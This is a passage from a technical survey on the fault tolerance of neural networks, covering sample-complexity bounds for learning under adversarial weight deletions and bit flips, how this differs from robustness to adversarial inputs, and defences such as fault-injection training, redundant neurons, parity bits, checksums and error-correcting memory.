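The square may come from the method of proof. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) studies a related problem with altered inputs, where an adversary picks the worst of k averages, and gives a bound that grows only as k log k. The result does not carry over directly because those k averages all use the same mixture of models.

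### Deleting a weight is deleting an input

Theorem 2 looks useless for deletions because the amount of data it requires more than doubles with each added weight. A neuron with 20 weights has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of deleted weights. Multiplying this by the VC dimension of 20 gives about 21 million examples, before dividing by ε².

For a single threshold neuron, a simple identity avoids this growth. Deleting the weight wᵢ removes the term wᵢxᵢ from the sum, and so does setting the input xᵢ to zero. If A is the set of deleted positions, then

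w_A · x = w · x_A

With the weights (3, 1, 1) and the input (1, 1, 1), deleting the first weight gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Changing the input to (0, 1, 1) instead also gives 2.

So instead of a million damaged neurons labelling n inputs, one can consider a single intact neuron labelling n million damaged inputs. Sauer's lemma gives a much smaller count for the second description. In the general argument, every additional fault contributes a separate labelling of the sample and multiplies the number of patterns by (n + 1)^d. Here it only gives the same neuron n more points to label. With n × 2^d points in all, the number of labellings is at most about

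(n × 2^d)^d = n^d × 2^(d²)

The logarithm of this number is of order d² + d log n, so the sample complexity is of order d²/ε², up to logarithms and the usual δ term. For 20 weights, d² is 400. The bound holds for any family of deletion sets, because no family can contain more than 2^d sets.

The same count gives an even lower figure for small families. If the family contains B sets, the neuron has n × B points to label, and d² becomes d × log₂B. The following figures are for 20 weights and omit constants, terms in log n and the division by ε².

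| Weights that can fail together | Deletion sets | General bound, B × d | Bound from the identity, d × log₂B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 21 | 420 | 88 |
| At most 2 | 211 | 4,220 | 154 |
| Any number | 1,048,576 | about 21 million | 400 |

The identity also makes older work on missing inputs relevant to weight faults. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) is about linear classifiers when an adversary can delete inputs, choosing which ones separately for each example. Its motivating examples were spam filters and incomplete medical tests, but for a single neuron, deleting inputs is the same problem as deleting weights.

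Their bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, rather than its square, if the classifier gets most training examples right by a comfortable margin. Suppose a neuron has 20 inputs and 20 weights, all between −1 and 1, and the adversary can delete any five. Suppose also that on each of 10,000 training examples, the weighted sum has the right sign and a size of at least 4/3 whatever the adversary deletes. By the theorem, the fault-tolerant risk is then at most about 0.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Unlike the d² bound, this figure includes all the constants. But it requires a neuron that achieves this margin, and one may not exist for the data.

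### Carrying the count through a network

In a deeper network, the identity applies to each neuron separately, but the inputs to a later layer depend on the damage to earlier ones. Wu and colleagues therefore track a list of damaged signals that grows from layer to layer. They consider networks of L layers with d inputs, N threshold neurons in every layer except the last, and one output neuron. Neighbouring layers are fully connected, so the network has dN + (L − 2)N² + N weights.

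The list starts with the n training inputs. Each of the N neurons in the first layer can lose a different subset of its d connections, so the layer as a whole can receive up to 2^(dN) damaged versions of one input, or n × 2^(dN) in total. The layer has dN weights. By Sauer's lemma, it can respond to the whole list in at most

(n × 2^(dN))^(dN) = n^(dN) × 2^(d²N²)

ways.

The next layer receives the results. It has N² incoming connections, which can fail in up to 2^(N²) combinations, so the list becomes longer by that factor. The same happens at every later layer, and after ℓ such steps the list has at most n × 2^(dN + ℓN²) entries. A layer with N² weights can respond to a list of that length in at most

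n^(N²) × 2^(dN³ + ℓN⁴)

ways. Multiplying the counts for all the layers gives a total with an exponent of order d²N² + dLN³ + L²N⁴, apart from terms in log n.

By the last layer, the list includes the output of every damaged network on every training example, so it determines all the faulty losses. Massart's lemma again turns the logarithm of the count into a number of examples, and the result is Theorem 3, a sample complexity of order

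(dLN³ + L²N⁴ + d²N² + log(1/δ)) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. The number of deletion sets does not appear. It affects only the length of the list, and the proof already allows for every possible deletion.

For a network with ten inputs, three layers and N = 10, the three terms are 30,000, 90,000 and 10,000, which sum to 130,000. This network has 210 weights, and the general bound multiplies the number of deletion sets by a VC dimension of roughly 210.

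| Weights that can fail together | Deletion sets | General bound | Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 211 | 44,000 | 130,000 |
| At most 2 | 22,156 | 4.7 million | 130,000 |
| At most 5 | 3.3 billion | 7 × 10¹¹ | 130,000 |
| Any number | 1.6 × 10⁶³ | 3 × 10⁶⁵ | 130,000 |

These figures again leave out constants, logarithms and the division by ε². With ε = 0.05, that division raises 130,000 to 52 million. The general bound is better when only one weight can fail, so an engineer should calculate both bounds.

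### How loose the network bound is

Wu and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound for deletions in networks. They point out that a neural network can represent the models that each mark one point, so some fault maps for networks require data in proportion to B. But those maps are not deletions, and deletions could require far less data than the upper bound in Theorem 3.

The count in the proof is higher than necessary. After the first layer, every signal is 0 or 1, and deleting connections only changes one pattern of N zeros and ones into another. A later neuron therefore receives at most 2^N different inputs, however many examples and deletions there are, and its N weights can label those in at most about 2^(N²) ways. The long list is needed only in the first layer, where each neuron receives at most n × 2^d different inputs. Counting this way reduces the exponent to about d²N +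 (L − 2)N³ + N². In the example, the exponent falls from 130,000 to 2,100, with the terms in log n left out of both figures.

Both counts depend on threshold neurons. A ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so the next layer has no fixed list of possible input patterns. Bit flips cause a different difficulty because the change to a weight depends on its stored value. Flipping the first of four bits turns 5 into 13 but turns 13 into 5, so no single change to the input has the same effect as the flip for all weights.

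Wu and colleagues list ReLU networks, faults in neurons' outputs and precision errors as open directions. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an extension of their theorems to other activation functions or to bit flips, or a tighter bound for networks. The earlier analysis by Tsai and colleagues concerns weight changes of limited size and does not provide these results. Theoretical work has continued on altered inputs, for example in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026).

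For weights stored in a fixed number of bits, however, a standard argument covers all these cases. If the memory can hold M different parameter settings, the network has only M possible faulty losses, each a fixed function of the example. The sample averages of all M are then close to their true values at once, and

n ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ) / ε²

examples are enough. The formula holds for any activation function and any fault map, including adversarial bit flips, because it never uses the number of faults. It does not contradict the lower bound, since the construction with B faults needs so many different models that ln M itself grows in proportion to B.

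With 210 eight-bit weights, M is 2¹⁶⁸⁰. For an excess risk of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 935,000 examples, with all constants included. For this network, Theorem 3 mainly helps explain why deletions are easier than their number suggests. Neither result helps much with large networks. For the network that Stutz and colleagues tested, which has 5.5 million eight-bit weights, the formula gives about 24 billion examples.

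### When the best network is useless

As with random faults, even the best network in the class may be poor. The single neuron with 20 weights is an extreme case. An adversary that can delete any number of weights can delete all 20, which makes the sum 0 and the output 1. This causes an error on every example with label 0, so no training can push the risk below the share of such examples.

A neuron whose weights are all zero already achieves this minimum. It always outputs 1, even after deletions. The learner could return it without seeing any data, so the 400 in the table is an overestimate here. The guarantee is also worthless if half the examples have label 0. Limiting deletions or protecting the bias makes the problem more meaningful. An engineer should therefore check the faulty loss on the sample before collecting more data. If the lowest loss the learner can find is 40 per cent, the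 fault map or the architecture probably has to change.

### Finding the best setting

The theorems also assume that the learner finds the setting with the lowest average faulty loss, and no known method does this efficiently in general. Even without faults, finding the threshold neuron with the fewest training errors is NP-hard. Dekel and colleagues call the version with deletions a difficult combinatorial problem and do not try to solve it directly.

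For a single neuron, the adversary's choice is easy to calculate. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) ranks the inputs by how much each contributes to the right answer and deletes those that contribute most. With weights (3, 1, 1), input (1, 1, 1) and label 1, the contributions are 3, 1 and 1, so the most damaging single deletion removes the first input.

They then replace the count of errors with the hinge loss, which is never smaller than the number of errors and falls steadily as the sum moves towards the right side. This makes training a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. They tested the method on data with 20 inputs, one of them much more informative than the others. As they deleted that input more often, an ordinary classifier became less accurate, while the new one's accuracy hardly changed. Dekel and colleagues use a linear program instead. Its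 direct form has a separate constraint for every possible deletion, but they found an equivalent program of manageable size for the case where all inputs count equally. Both methods minimize the hinge loss, so neither is guaranteed to find the setting with the fewest errors.

In a deeper network, even the adversary's choice is hard to calculate. Suppose every input is 1 and feeds its own first-layer neuron, which outputs 1 if the connection is intact and 0 if the adversary has deleted it. The adversary can then send any pattern of 0s and 1s to the later layers, which can compute any logical formula. Deciding whether some set of deletions makes the network output 1 then amounts to deciding whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

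*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves a stronger result about finding the neurons vital to a circuit's behaviour, but the result does not carry over to feedforward networks. Simulating the circuit is already PSPACE-hard in that paper's setting, whereas anyone can run a feedforward network quickly, one layer at a time. Wurm's hardness proof for parameters that vary within a range needs stored parameters that the network uses in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard without such sharing, or when only one parameter can change.

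Wu and colleagues' heuristic of estimating the faulty loss from sampled faults is less reliable when an adversary picks the faults than when they occur at random. The learner has to use the worst sampled fault, which can be much milder than the worst possible one. If only one of the 3.3 billion deletion sets in the example ruins the network, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in three million chance of including it. Threshold neurons add another problem because a slight change to a weight usually changes no outputs, so the learner has no direction to follow.

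### An adversary who acts only once

Much of the extra data is unnecessary if the adversary has to choose one fault for all inputs. Wu and colleagues note that a standard argument covers this case. With (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant, the sample risk of every network in the class is close to its true risk. The class also contains the damaged networks, so this holds for the worst damaged version of each setting. Learning against this adversary therefore needs no more data than ordinary learning, however many faults are available. In the class where each model marks one point, such an adversary could cause an error on only one of the 2B points.

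However, the calculation can be harder when the adversary must delete the same inputs from every example. Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to train against this kind of deletion. When the adversary chooses separately for each example, ranking the inputs by their contributions finds the worst deletion. With a shared deletion, inputs that matter for some examples matter less for others, and the only exact method they offer is to try every combination. This is practical only when there are few combinations, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to delete ten pixels from a 784-pixel image.

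## Why robustness to altered inputs is a different property

For a single threshold neuron, deleting a weight has the same effect as deleting an input, so a theorem about one also applies to the other. This equivalence does not hold in general for whole networks, which can have either kind of robustness without the other. Results on altered inputs, which have attracted much more research, therefore may not carry over to damaged parameters.

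### An intact network and a changed input

In the input problem, the parameters keep their trained values and an adversary replaces the input x with another input x′ from an allowed set V(x). For a greyscale image, V(x) might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most 3 per cent of full brightness. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions two well-known cases: noise too faint to see that makes an image classifier err, and small stickers on a traffic sign that fool a self-driving car. A model h is robust to such changes if its robust risk is low:

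R_V(h) = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ sup_{x′∈V(x)} ℓ(h(x′), y) ]

This looks like the fault-tolerant risk under an adversary, except that the supremum runs over inputs instead of damaged parameter settings.

| | Altered input | Parameter fault |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | The stored weights |
| Who or what causes it | Anyone who can influence what the network receives | Failing hardware, compression, or someone who can write to the memory |
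| When it happens | Before the network processes that input | At any time after training |
| Which predictions it can harm | The one made from that input | Every later one, until someone restores the weights |

The last row has exceptions, since a sticker affects every photograph of the same sign and a fault may matter for only a few inputs. But a car that has misread one sign can still read the next, while a damaged weight stays in the network for every later input. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui make the same distinction, treating the input nodes as clients of the network and not as parts of it.

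Protecting a network against corrupted parameters usually does not protect it against altered inputs, or vice versa. Error-correcting memory keeps the weights at their trained values, but a sticker on an object that fools the trained network will still fool it. A filter that removes suspicious noise from images cannot detect a flipped bit in the weights.

### Neither property implies the other

Robust risk depends only on the function that a network computes, because its formula uses only the outputs of h. Fault tolerance also depends on how the parameters produce that function. The two earlier networks with output weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) compute the same function, so they have the same robust risk for every choice of V, and no test that only alters inputs can distinguish them. However, the second network tolerates the loss of its first connection better.

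Redundancy can make a network tolerate faults without making it more robust to altered inputs. Suppose an engineer stores three separate copies of a network and takes a majority vote of their answers. If the voting circuit works, the system survives any fault confined to one copy. But without faults it computes the same function as the original network, so an altered image that fooled the original fools all three copies.

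A single neuron can also tolerate many deletions and still be sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and its weighted sum for some image is 0.5. Deleting one weight changes the sum by at most 0.01, so an adversary needs at least 51 deletions to make it negative. But moving every input by 0.06 in the most harmful direction lowers the sum by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.6, which makes it negative and changes the decision. If the directions were random, the sum would typically change by only about 0.02.

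### Writing an altered input as a fault

Wu and colleagues show that the two properties are nevertheless formally linked, because one can describe every input problem as a fault problem. For a model h(w, ·), they define the damaged versions of w as all functions g such that, for each x, g(x) = h(w, x′) for some x′ in V(x). Instead of replacing x with x′, the adversary leaves x unchanged and picks a damaged version that outputs h(w, x′) on x. The loss is the same, so the robust risk of the model equals the fault-tolerant risk of w.

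The difficulty is that the damaged versions usually lie outside the hypothesis class. In the earlier example, each function labels a number 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise. If t = 4 and the adversary can move any number by up to 1, it can get either label for every number from 3 up to (but not including) 5. It can raise 3 to 4, which is labeled 1, and lower 4.5 to 3.5, which is labeled 0. One damaged version therefore labels 3 as 1 and 4.5 as 0, which no function in the class can do.

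The damaged versions can label any set of points in that range in every possible way, so adding them to the class would raise its VC dimension from 1 to infinity. The theorems about parameter faults require the damaged versions to stay inside the class, so an engineer cannot use this translation to apply those theorems to altered inputs.

Altering the inputs can have the same effect as a parameter fault if the adversary must make the same change to every input. Adding c to every number, for example, has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 4 to 4 − c. In a larger network, adding a fixed vector c to every input changes the sum in each first-layer neuron by w·c, where w is the neuron's weight vector, and a fault in the neuron's bias could do the same. A constant brightness error in a camera is therefore equivalent to damaged first-layer biases. Most work on altered inputs lets the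 adversary choose a different change for each input, which no single setting of the biases can reproduce.

An altered input cannot always reproduce the effect of a parameter fault. If an input connects to ten neurons in the first layer, deleting it has the same effect as removing all ten of its weights, while a failing memory cell may remove only one.

### The input as layer zero

Some work on fault tolerance treats the input as one more layer that can fail. In the supplement to their paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a faulty input "crashes at layer 0" and follow the error through the network just as they would follow one from a hidden layer. If the activation function has a slope of at most 1, the result is

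change in output ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₁‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖W_l‖ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer l can magnify a change. They also show that the earlier bound by El Mhamdi and Guerraoui behaves in the same way once one adds an extra layer to represent the input.

For example, suppose that the first-layer weights in the network with two hidden layers of ten sigmoid neurons are also at most 0.2, and that one input drops from 1 to 0. Each first-layer sum changes by at most 0.2 and each first-layer output by at most 0.05. Each second-layer sum then changes by at most 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1, each second-layer output by at most 0.025, and the final output by at most 10 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.025. This is half the bound for losing one first-layer neuron, because the error passes through one more layer, which halves it in this network.

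Because the bound is shared, small weights and gentle slopes limit both kinds of damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider such worst-case bounds too pessimistic for random hardware failures, but the worst case is relevant for someone who expects altered images.

### Counting changes and counting faults

The two problems also seem to require different amounts of data. If an adversary can choose among k versions of each input, the model has at most nk points to label in a sample of n examples. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label these points in at most (nk + 1)^d ways, and the labels determine every robust loss on the sample. With B possible faults per model, the n inputs stay the same, but B damaged models label them.

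| | k versions of each input | B faults in each model |
|---|---|---|
| What receives labels | nk points, from one intact model | n points, from each of B damaged models |
| Possible patterns | at most (nk + 1)^d | at most (n + 1)^(Bd) |
| Data cost, apart from terms in log n | d log k | B × d |
| Cost for d = 20 and two choices | 20 | 40 |
| Cost for d = 20 and 1,000 choices | about 200 | 20,000 |
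| Cost for d = 20 and a million choices | about 400 | 20 million |

The last three rows use base 2 logarithms and omit constants and the division by ε or ε². The gap arises because a model's labels for some points restrict the labels it can give to others, whereas two damaged versions of a model need not have anything in common.

Attias and colleagues proved the d log k bound, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* uses it as a building block. The bound is finite for any finite k, even a very large one. If each of an image's 784 pixels can take 17 brightness values, k is about 10⁹⁶⁵, but its base-2 logarithm is only about 3,200. If the inputs are real numbers, k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

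The problem goes beyond the counting method. Earlier work showed that for some class of VC dimension 1 and some choice of V, no proper learner succeeds, however many examples it gets. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* proves that this can happen even when V(x) is an ordinary ball around x and the learner only has to do as well as the best model does against a slightly larger ball. The paper's learner avoids the problem by using a predictor from outside the class. It finds a model that does well on the altered sample, then labels each new point by the majority of that model's answers in a small region around the point.

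Learners that can output models outside the class could already succeed without such leeway, but the best general bound could be very large because it multiplied d by the dual VC dimension d*, the VC dimension after swapping the roles of models and inputs. For some classes, d* is as high as 2^(d+1) − 1, or about two million when d is 20.

### A vote of models removes the extra cost

Two papers in 2026 removed this factor. In August, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a number of examples proportional to d/ε is enough when some model in the class has a robust risk of zero. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that

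(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough in that case, up to a constant, and that

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

are enough when no model in the class is perfect. Ordinary learning has the same rates, so robustness to altered inputs costs at most a constant factor more data, whatever changes the adversary can make. Montasser also covers the imperfect case, but with extra logarithmic factors.

Both methods train many models on different parts of the sample and return their majority vote. To see why voting helps, suppose an image has three allowed versions and each of three models misclassifies a different one. An adversary can fool any single model by choosing the version it misclassifies, so each model has a robust loss of 1 on this image. The majority vote is correct on all three versions because only one model is wrong on each.

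Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for the case where some model is perfect. They take m examples and, for every subset, train a model that correctly classifies all allowed versions of the examples in that subset. They then leave out one example at a time and take a vote among all the models trained without it. The example counts as a mistake if the vote is wrong on at least one allowed version of it, and they fix one such version. By counting in two ways, they show that the number of mistakes, q, is at most 60d.

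For each mistake, at least half of the models trained without the example are wrong on its fixed version. Half of all subsets leave the example out, so at least a quarter of all models are wrong on that version. The average model is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q fixed versions. No model is wrong on more than q of them, so at least one model in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more.

By Sauer's lemma, the models can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on the q fixed versions when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore be fairly common, occurring for at least one subset in every 16 × (eq/d)^d. But a model is never wrong on an example it was trained on, so every subset that produces this pattern must leave out the same q/5 or more examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do that. Comparing the two fractions gives

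2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side grows only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q exceeds 60d.

A left-out example can serve as a new one because the models that vote on it were not trained on it. The average robust risk is therefore at most 60d/m. With d = 20 and m = 24,000 examples, this bound is 5 per cent. It does not depend on k, the number of allowed versions of each example, because the proof needs only one harmful version of each.

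Montasser's proof uses a similar idea but reaches it differently, by first showing that any fixed altered input fools only a small share of the models trained on different random samples. This holds even though an adversary might fool each model with an input chosen for it. Both papers then combine votes from samples of different sizes to turn an average guarantee into one that holds with high probability.

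The vote can take a lot of computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact version trains a model for each of the 2^m subsets. Montasser's version needs a number of models proportional to d*, plus a term for the confidence level. This number is manageable for single threshold neurons, where d* equals d, but for some classes it is exponential in d. Montasser proves that for some classes, any learner that uses the same training procedure fewer than d* times can fail regardless of how much data it has. In ordinary learning, a vote of three models is enough to reach the best possible rate. Both papers also assume that the training procedure finds the model with the fewest robust errors on its sample, which may itself be hard to compute.

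The theorems are about votes and compare the hardest data distributions for each problem, so they do not contradict what happens in practice when a single network is trained on altered images. Such a network often does well on altered training images and much worse on new ones, and longer training can widen the gap. Earlier work has shown that, for a particular distribution, ordinary learning may be easy while robust learning may need much more data.

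### Why this does not settle parameter faults

Neither 2026 paper considers damaged parameters, so neither shows that a vote would also remove the factor B for parameter faults. The rest of this subsection is reasoning from their proofs, not a published result.

A vote among 20 neurons with 20 weights each involves 400 weights, so at a fixed failure rate it has 20 times as many faults as a single neuron. The original fault map does not cover the vote, so the engineer has to specify a new set of faults for it, including faults in the circuit that counts the votes.

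The proof also fails for parameter faults. It relies on every voter receiving the same altered input, so that one can fix a single harmful version of each example and count how intact models label it. With parameter faults, the adversary can damage each voter differently, so the harmful fault depends on the voter and there is no fixed list of points to label. Counting the patterns for B separate faults brings back the factor B.

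The theorem does apply to deleted weights in one special case, where the voters are single threshold neurons and each fault deletes the same connections in all of them, as happens when the wire carrying an input breaks. Deleting those weights is the same as deleting the input, so the 2026 result applies and gives a bound of order d instead of the d² that Wu and colleagues obtained for a single neuron. The bound no longer applies if each neuron has its own memory and can lose different weights.

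Voting can also help in cases the 2026 proof does not cover. Wu and colleagues used a construction to show that each fault can require another training example. With B = 2, a fault turns each model into one of two others, each of which errs on one of six inputs. A learner could return a vote of the three models whose pairs are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. However the adversary damages them, at most one of the three is wrong on any of the six inputs, so the majority is always right if the votes are counted reliably. This vote needs no training data, although a learner that must return a single model needs a number of examples that grows with B. The lower bound therefore does not apply to votes. Whether voting helps for every fault map remains to be proved.

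### What training does to each property

Theory shows that a network can have one of these properties without the other, but ordinary training methods might still improve both. The evidence on whether they do is indirect, because studies usually measure only one property.

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* tests weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps weights small. The researchers trained a four-layer network to read house numbers, with and without weight decay, then altered 1,000 test images by increasing amounts. The network trained with weight decay was less accurate on clean images, at 90 per cent compared with 94, but its accuracy fell more gradually as the alterations grew.

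They measured degradation by how many bits of information the network's answer gave about the true digit, with a maximum of about 3.2. When the alterations pushed each digit towards the next one up, the information fell by about 0.5 bits with weight decay and 0.75 without. It then rose again because heavily altered images of a 3, for example, were all classified as 4, so the answer revealed the original digit even though accuracy had fallen to zero. Random noise did the least harm to both networks.

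The researchers also started from pure noise and altered it until each network classified it as a particular digit with full confidence. The resulting images contained recognizable digits when the network had been trained with weight decay, but most still looked like noise when it had not.

This is reasonable evidence that weight decay helps against altered inputs, at least for one small architecture. The researchers did not damage the weights of either network, so the experiment cannot show whether the network that handled altered inputs better would also have tolerated more faults. The paper's remark that modern architectures may have some tolerance to internal faults is not based on its own tests.

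Smaller weights may have mixed effects. They lower the bound on the harm from both a failed neuron and an altered input. But halving a threshold neuron's weights from (6, 2, 2) to (3, 1, 1) makes it more sensitive to weight changes of a fixed size without changing its robustness to altered inputs.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues made their networks more fault tolerant with dropout, but did not test whether it also helps against altered inputs. They also cite evidence that networks which predict well on new examples are not always fault tolerant, so good results on one desirable property are a poor guide to another.

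An engineer who needs both properties therefore has to test for both, preferably at the same time. For the neuron with 1,000 inputs and a sum of 0.5, losing 30 weights can lower the sum to 0.2, and so can moving every input by 0.03. Neither change alone alters the neuron's decision, but together they can bring the sum to about −0.09 and change it. Zhang and colleagues' verifier for bit flips can already check both together on small networks, since it can let every pixel vary slightly while a parameter is damaged.

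## Making a network withstand more damage

An engineer whose network fails its tests can change how the network is trained, add spare components, protect the memory that holds its weights, or check it for damage while it runs. These measures cover different faults, so which are worth using depends on the fault map. The table lists them roughly in the order they apply.

| When | Measure | Faults it covers | Main cost |
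|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Injecting faults or noise | Random faults like the injected ones | Up to twice the computation, some accuracy |
| Training | Limits and penalties on weights | Deletions, and flips in integer formats | Some accuracy |
| After training | Copies of neurons or of the whole network | Deletions, or any fault in one copy if the copies vote | Memory and computation for every copy |
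| After training | Rotating a language model's weights | Flips in weights that multiply extreme inputs | Slightly slower answers |
| Storage | Integer formats and range checks | Flips that make a weight enormous | Some precision, or a comparison per weight |
| Storage | ECC | One flipped bit per block of memory | Some memory and speed |
| In use | Checksums and clean copies | Changes since the last check | Reading the weights again |
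| In use | Control over who can write to memory | Tampering by an intruder | Isolation and administration |

### Training with faults

At each step of fault-injection training, the program draws a new fault from the assumed distribution and runs the damaged network on a few examples. It then calculates the gradient of the damaged network's loss and uses it to update the undamaged weights.

Suppose a neuron outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its weights are (2, 0), and the only example is the input (1, 1) with a target of 2. The loss is half the squared error. With both weights intact, the output is 2, so ordinary training changes nothing. If a training step deletes w₁, the output falls to 0, which is 2 too low, so the gradient for w₂ is −2. The gradient for w₁ is 0 because the output doesn't depend on a deleted weight. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises by 0.2, and once the program restores w₁, the weights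 are (2, 0.2). If the next step injects no fault, the output is 2.2 and the correction lowers both weights by 0.02.

Over many steps, w₂ takes over part of w₁'s contribution to the output. If each weight fails independently with probability 0.1, the average loss is lowest, at 0.105, when both weights are about 1.05. The original weights give an average loss of 0.2.

Stutz and colleagues also run the undamaged network at each training step and add its gradient, to keep the undamaged network accurate. This roughly doubles the computation. Combined with a limit on the size of the weights, the method let them cut energy use by about 20 per cent on a task with ten image categories while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Cutting energy use by 30 per cent lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Jacobson and colleagues' network was about 12 percentage points more accurate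 under noise when it had been trained with the same noise.

Training with injected faults can stop helping when the real faults differ from the injected ones. The network that Stutz and colleagues trained on a single pattern of bit flips made about eight times as many errors under other patterns. Drawing a new pattern at every step avoids this problem, but the rate of injected flips still matters. At a rate of 1 per cent, any particular bit flips in about one step in 100. At one in a million, most bits never flip during 100,000 training steps, so the network is trained on few, if any, of the rare flips that would ruin it.

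Dropout is also a kind of fault injection, but the usual version compensates for the neurons it removes. When it switches off 20 per cent of a network's neurons, it multiplies the outputs of the others by 1.25, which keeps the average sum the same. Failing hardware does not do this, so a network trained with dropout has learned to cope with missing neurons but not with the resulting fall in the average sum.

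### Weight limits and penalties

Limiting the size of each weight forces a network to spread its computation over more weights. If a neuron's inputs are all 1 and its weighted sum has to reach 1, a single weight could supply the whole sum. With a limit of 0.05, at least 20 weights have to contribute, and losing one removes at most a twentieth of the sum. The limit also narrows the range of values that an eight-bit format has to cover, so flipping the top bit changes a weight by at most about 0.05. Stutz and colleagues found that limiting the weights was quite effective even without injecting faults during training.

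Sharpness-aware training prepares a network for small worst-case changes to its weights instead of random ones. Each step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations per step. Jacobson and colleagues found that the method protects poorly against large noise, so it suits an analogue chip with slight drift better than a memory in which high-order bits flip.

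Using the propagation formulas takes less computation, because the training program can add the predicted damage to the loss without injecting faults. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use their variance formula, which sums the squares of the neurons' contributions. For 100 neurons that each contribute 0.01, the sum is 0.01. If one neuron contributes 0.6 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.4, it is about 0.36. Minimizing this penalty pushes training towards even contributions, although the formula relies on the assumption that failures are rare and independent.

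### Spare neurons and votes

An engineer can also add redundancy to a trained network. Phatak and Koren make several copies of each hidden neuron and divide its outgoing weights among them, so the next neuron receives the same sum. For example, four copies with outgoing weights of 0.125 can replace a hidden neuron that outputs 1 and has an outgoing weight of 0.5. Deleting one of these weights then removes 0.125 from the sum instead of 0.5. In general, splitting a neuron into r copies divides the effect of deleting one outgoing weight by r.

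The same change barely helps against a flipped exponent bit. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768 and 0.125 into 8,192. The second error is still a quarter of the first, but either one is far larger than the rest of the sum if the other terms are around 1. A random flip of this kind is also four times as likely, because it can happen in four weights instead of one.

Copying helps more when weights are stored as integers, provided every weight in the group shrinks. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, flipping its top bit changes it by about 0.5. Dividing every weight in the group by four makes both the scale and the error four times smaller. If another weight of 0.5 remains in the group, the scale cannot shrink and the copies do not reduce the error from this flip.

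In Phatak and Koren's simulations, copying usually took much more than the theoretical minimum of threefold redundancy to survive every possible single fault. They concluded that, for most networks, the best way to tolerate all single faults is to run three complete copies and take a majority vote. Voting also handles exponent flips, because the size of a wrong value doesn't affect the result. The copies need separate memories, since a defect that affects two of them could let them outvote the third, and the circuit that counts the votes can still fail.

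For language models, FaR ("Forget and Rewire") provides redundancy without adding neurons. It finds connections that contribute little and uses them to do part of what important connections do. Liu and Chen tested four models protected by FaR against the random bit flips that had occasionally made unprotected models collapse. None collapsed in 1,000 trials per model. But models using their version of FaR took 2.5 to 8.6 times as long as unprotected ones to process a prompt. Liu and Chen did not fully optimize the software, so a better version might be faster.

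### Formats, range checks and checksums

Storing weights as eight-bit integers removes the exponent bits, where flips can do the most damage, usually with only a small loss of precision. If a network needs floating-point weights, a range check can catch the same flips. For example, if every weight in a layer lies between −0.8 and 0.8, the program can detect a flip that turns 0.01 into 3 × 10³⁶ and replace the value with zero. This has the same effect as deleting the weight, which most networks tolerate well unless it is a super weight. The check misses any error that stays within the range, such as a reversed sign.

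A parity bit detects smaller changes. It is an extra bit, set so that the total number of 1s is even, and any single flip makes that total odd. Karamat and colleagues' method for image transformers needs no extra memory because it stores the parity in the last bit of each weight, where a change has little effect. It sets a weight to zero when the parity is wrong. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent up to a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The method doesn't detect two flips in the same weight, because they leave the total even.

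A checksum covers many weights at once. RADAR, another defence, stores a two-bit signature for each group of weights and recalculates it while the network runs. If the new signature differs from the stored one, RADAR switches off the whole group. In Liu and Chen's tests, signatures for groups of 512 weights increased storage by only 0.05 per cent.

RADAR removes a flipped bit by discarding the whole group of 512 weights that contains it, which can do more harm than the flip itself. The method works only when flips are rare. At the tested bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a group of 512 eight-bit weights has a 71 per cent chance of containing at least one flip. RADAR therefore discarded so much of each model that all 4,000 random trials ended in collapse, compared with only 38 without protection.

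Someone who knows how a short checksum works can also evade it. Liu and Chen had confirmed in three models that flipping a single bit could ruin the model. In each one, flipping one additional bit kept the checksum unchanged, so RADAR raised no alarm. A long cryptographic hash with a secret key would make it practically impossible to find changes that leave the hash the same, but it takes more computation.

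### How error-correcting memory repairs a flip

ECC memory can locate a flipped bit and flip it back. A simple example is a four-bit weight of 5, stored as 0101. The memory places these four bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a longer block and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits.

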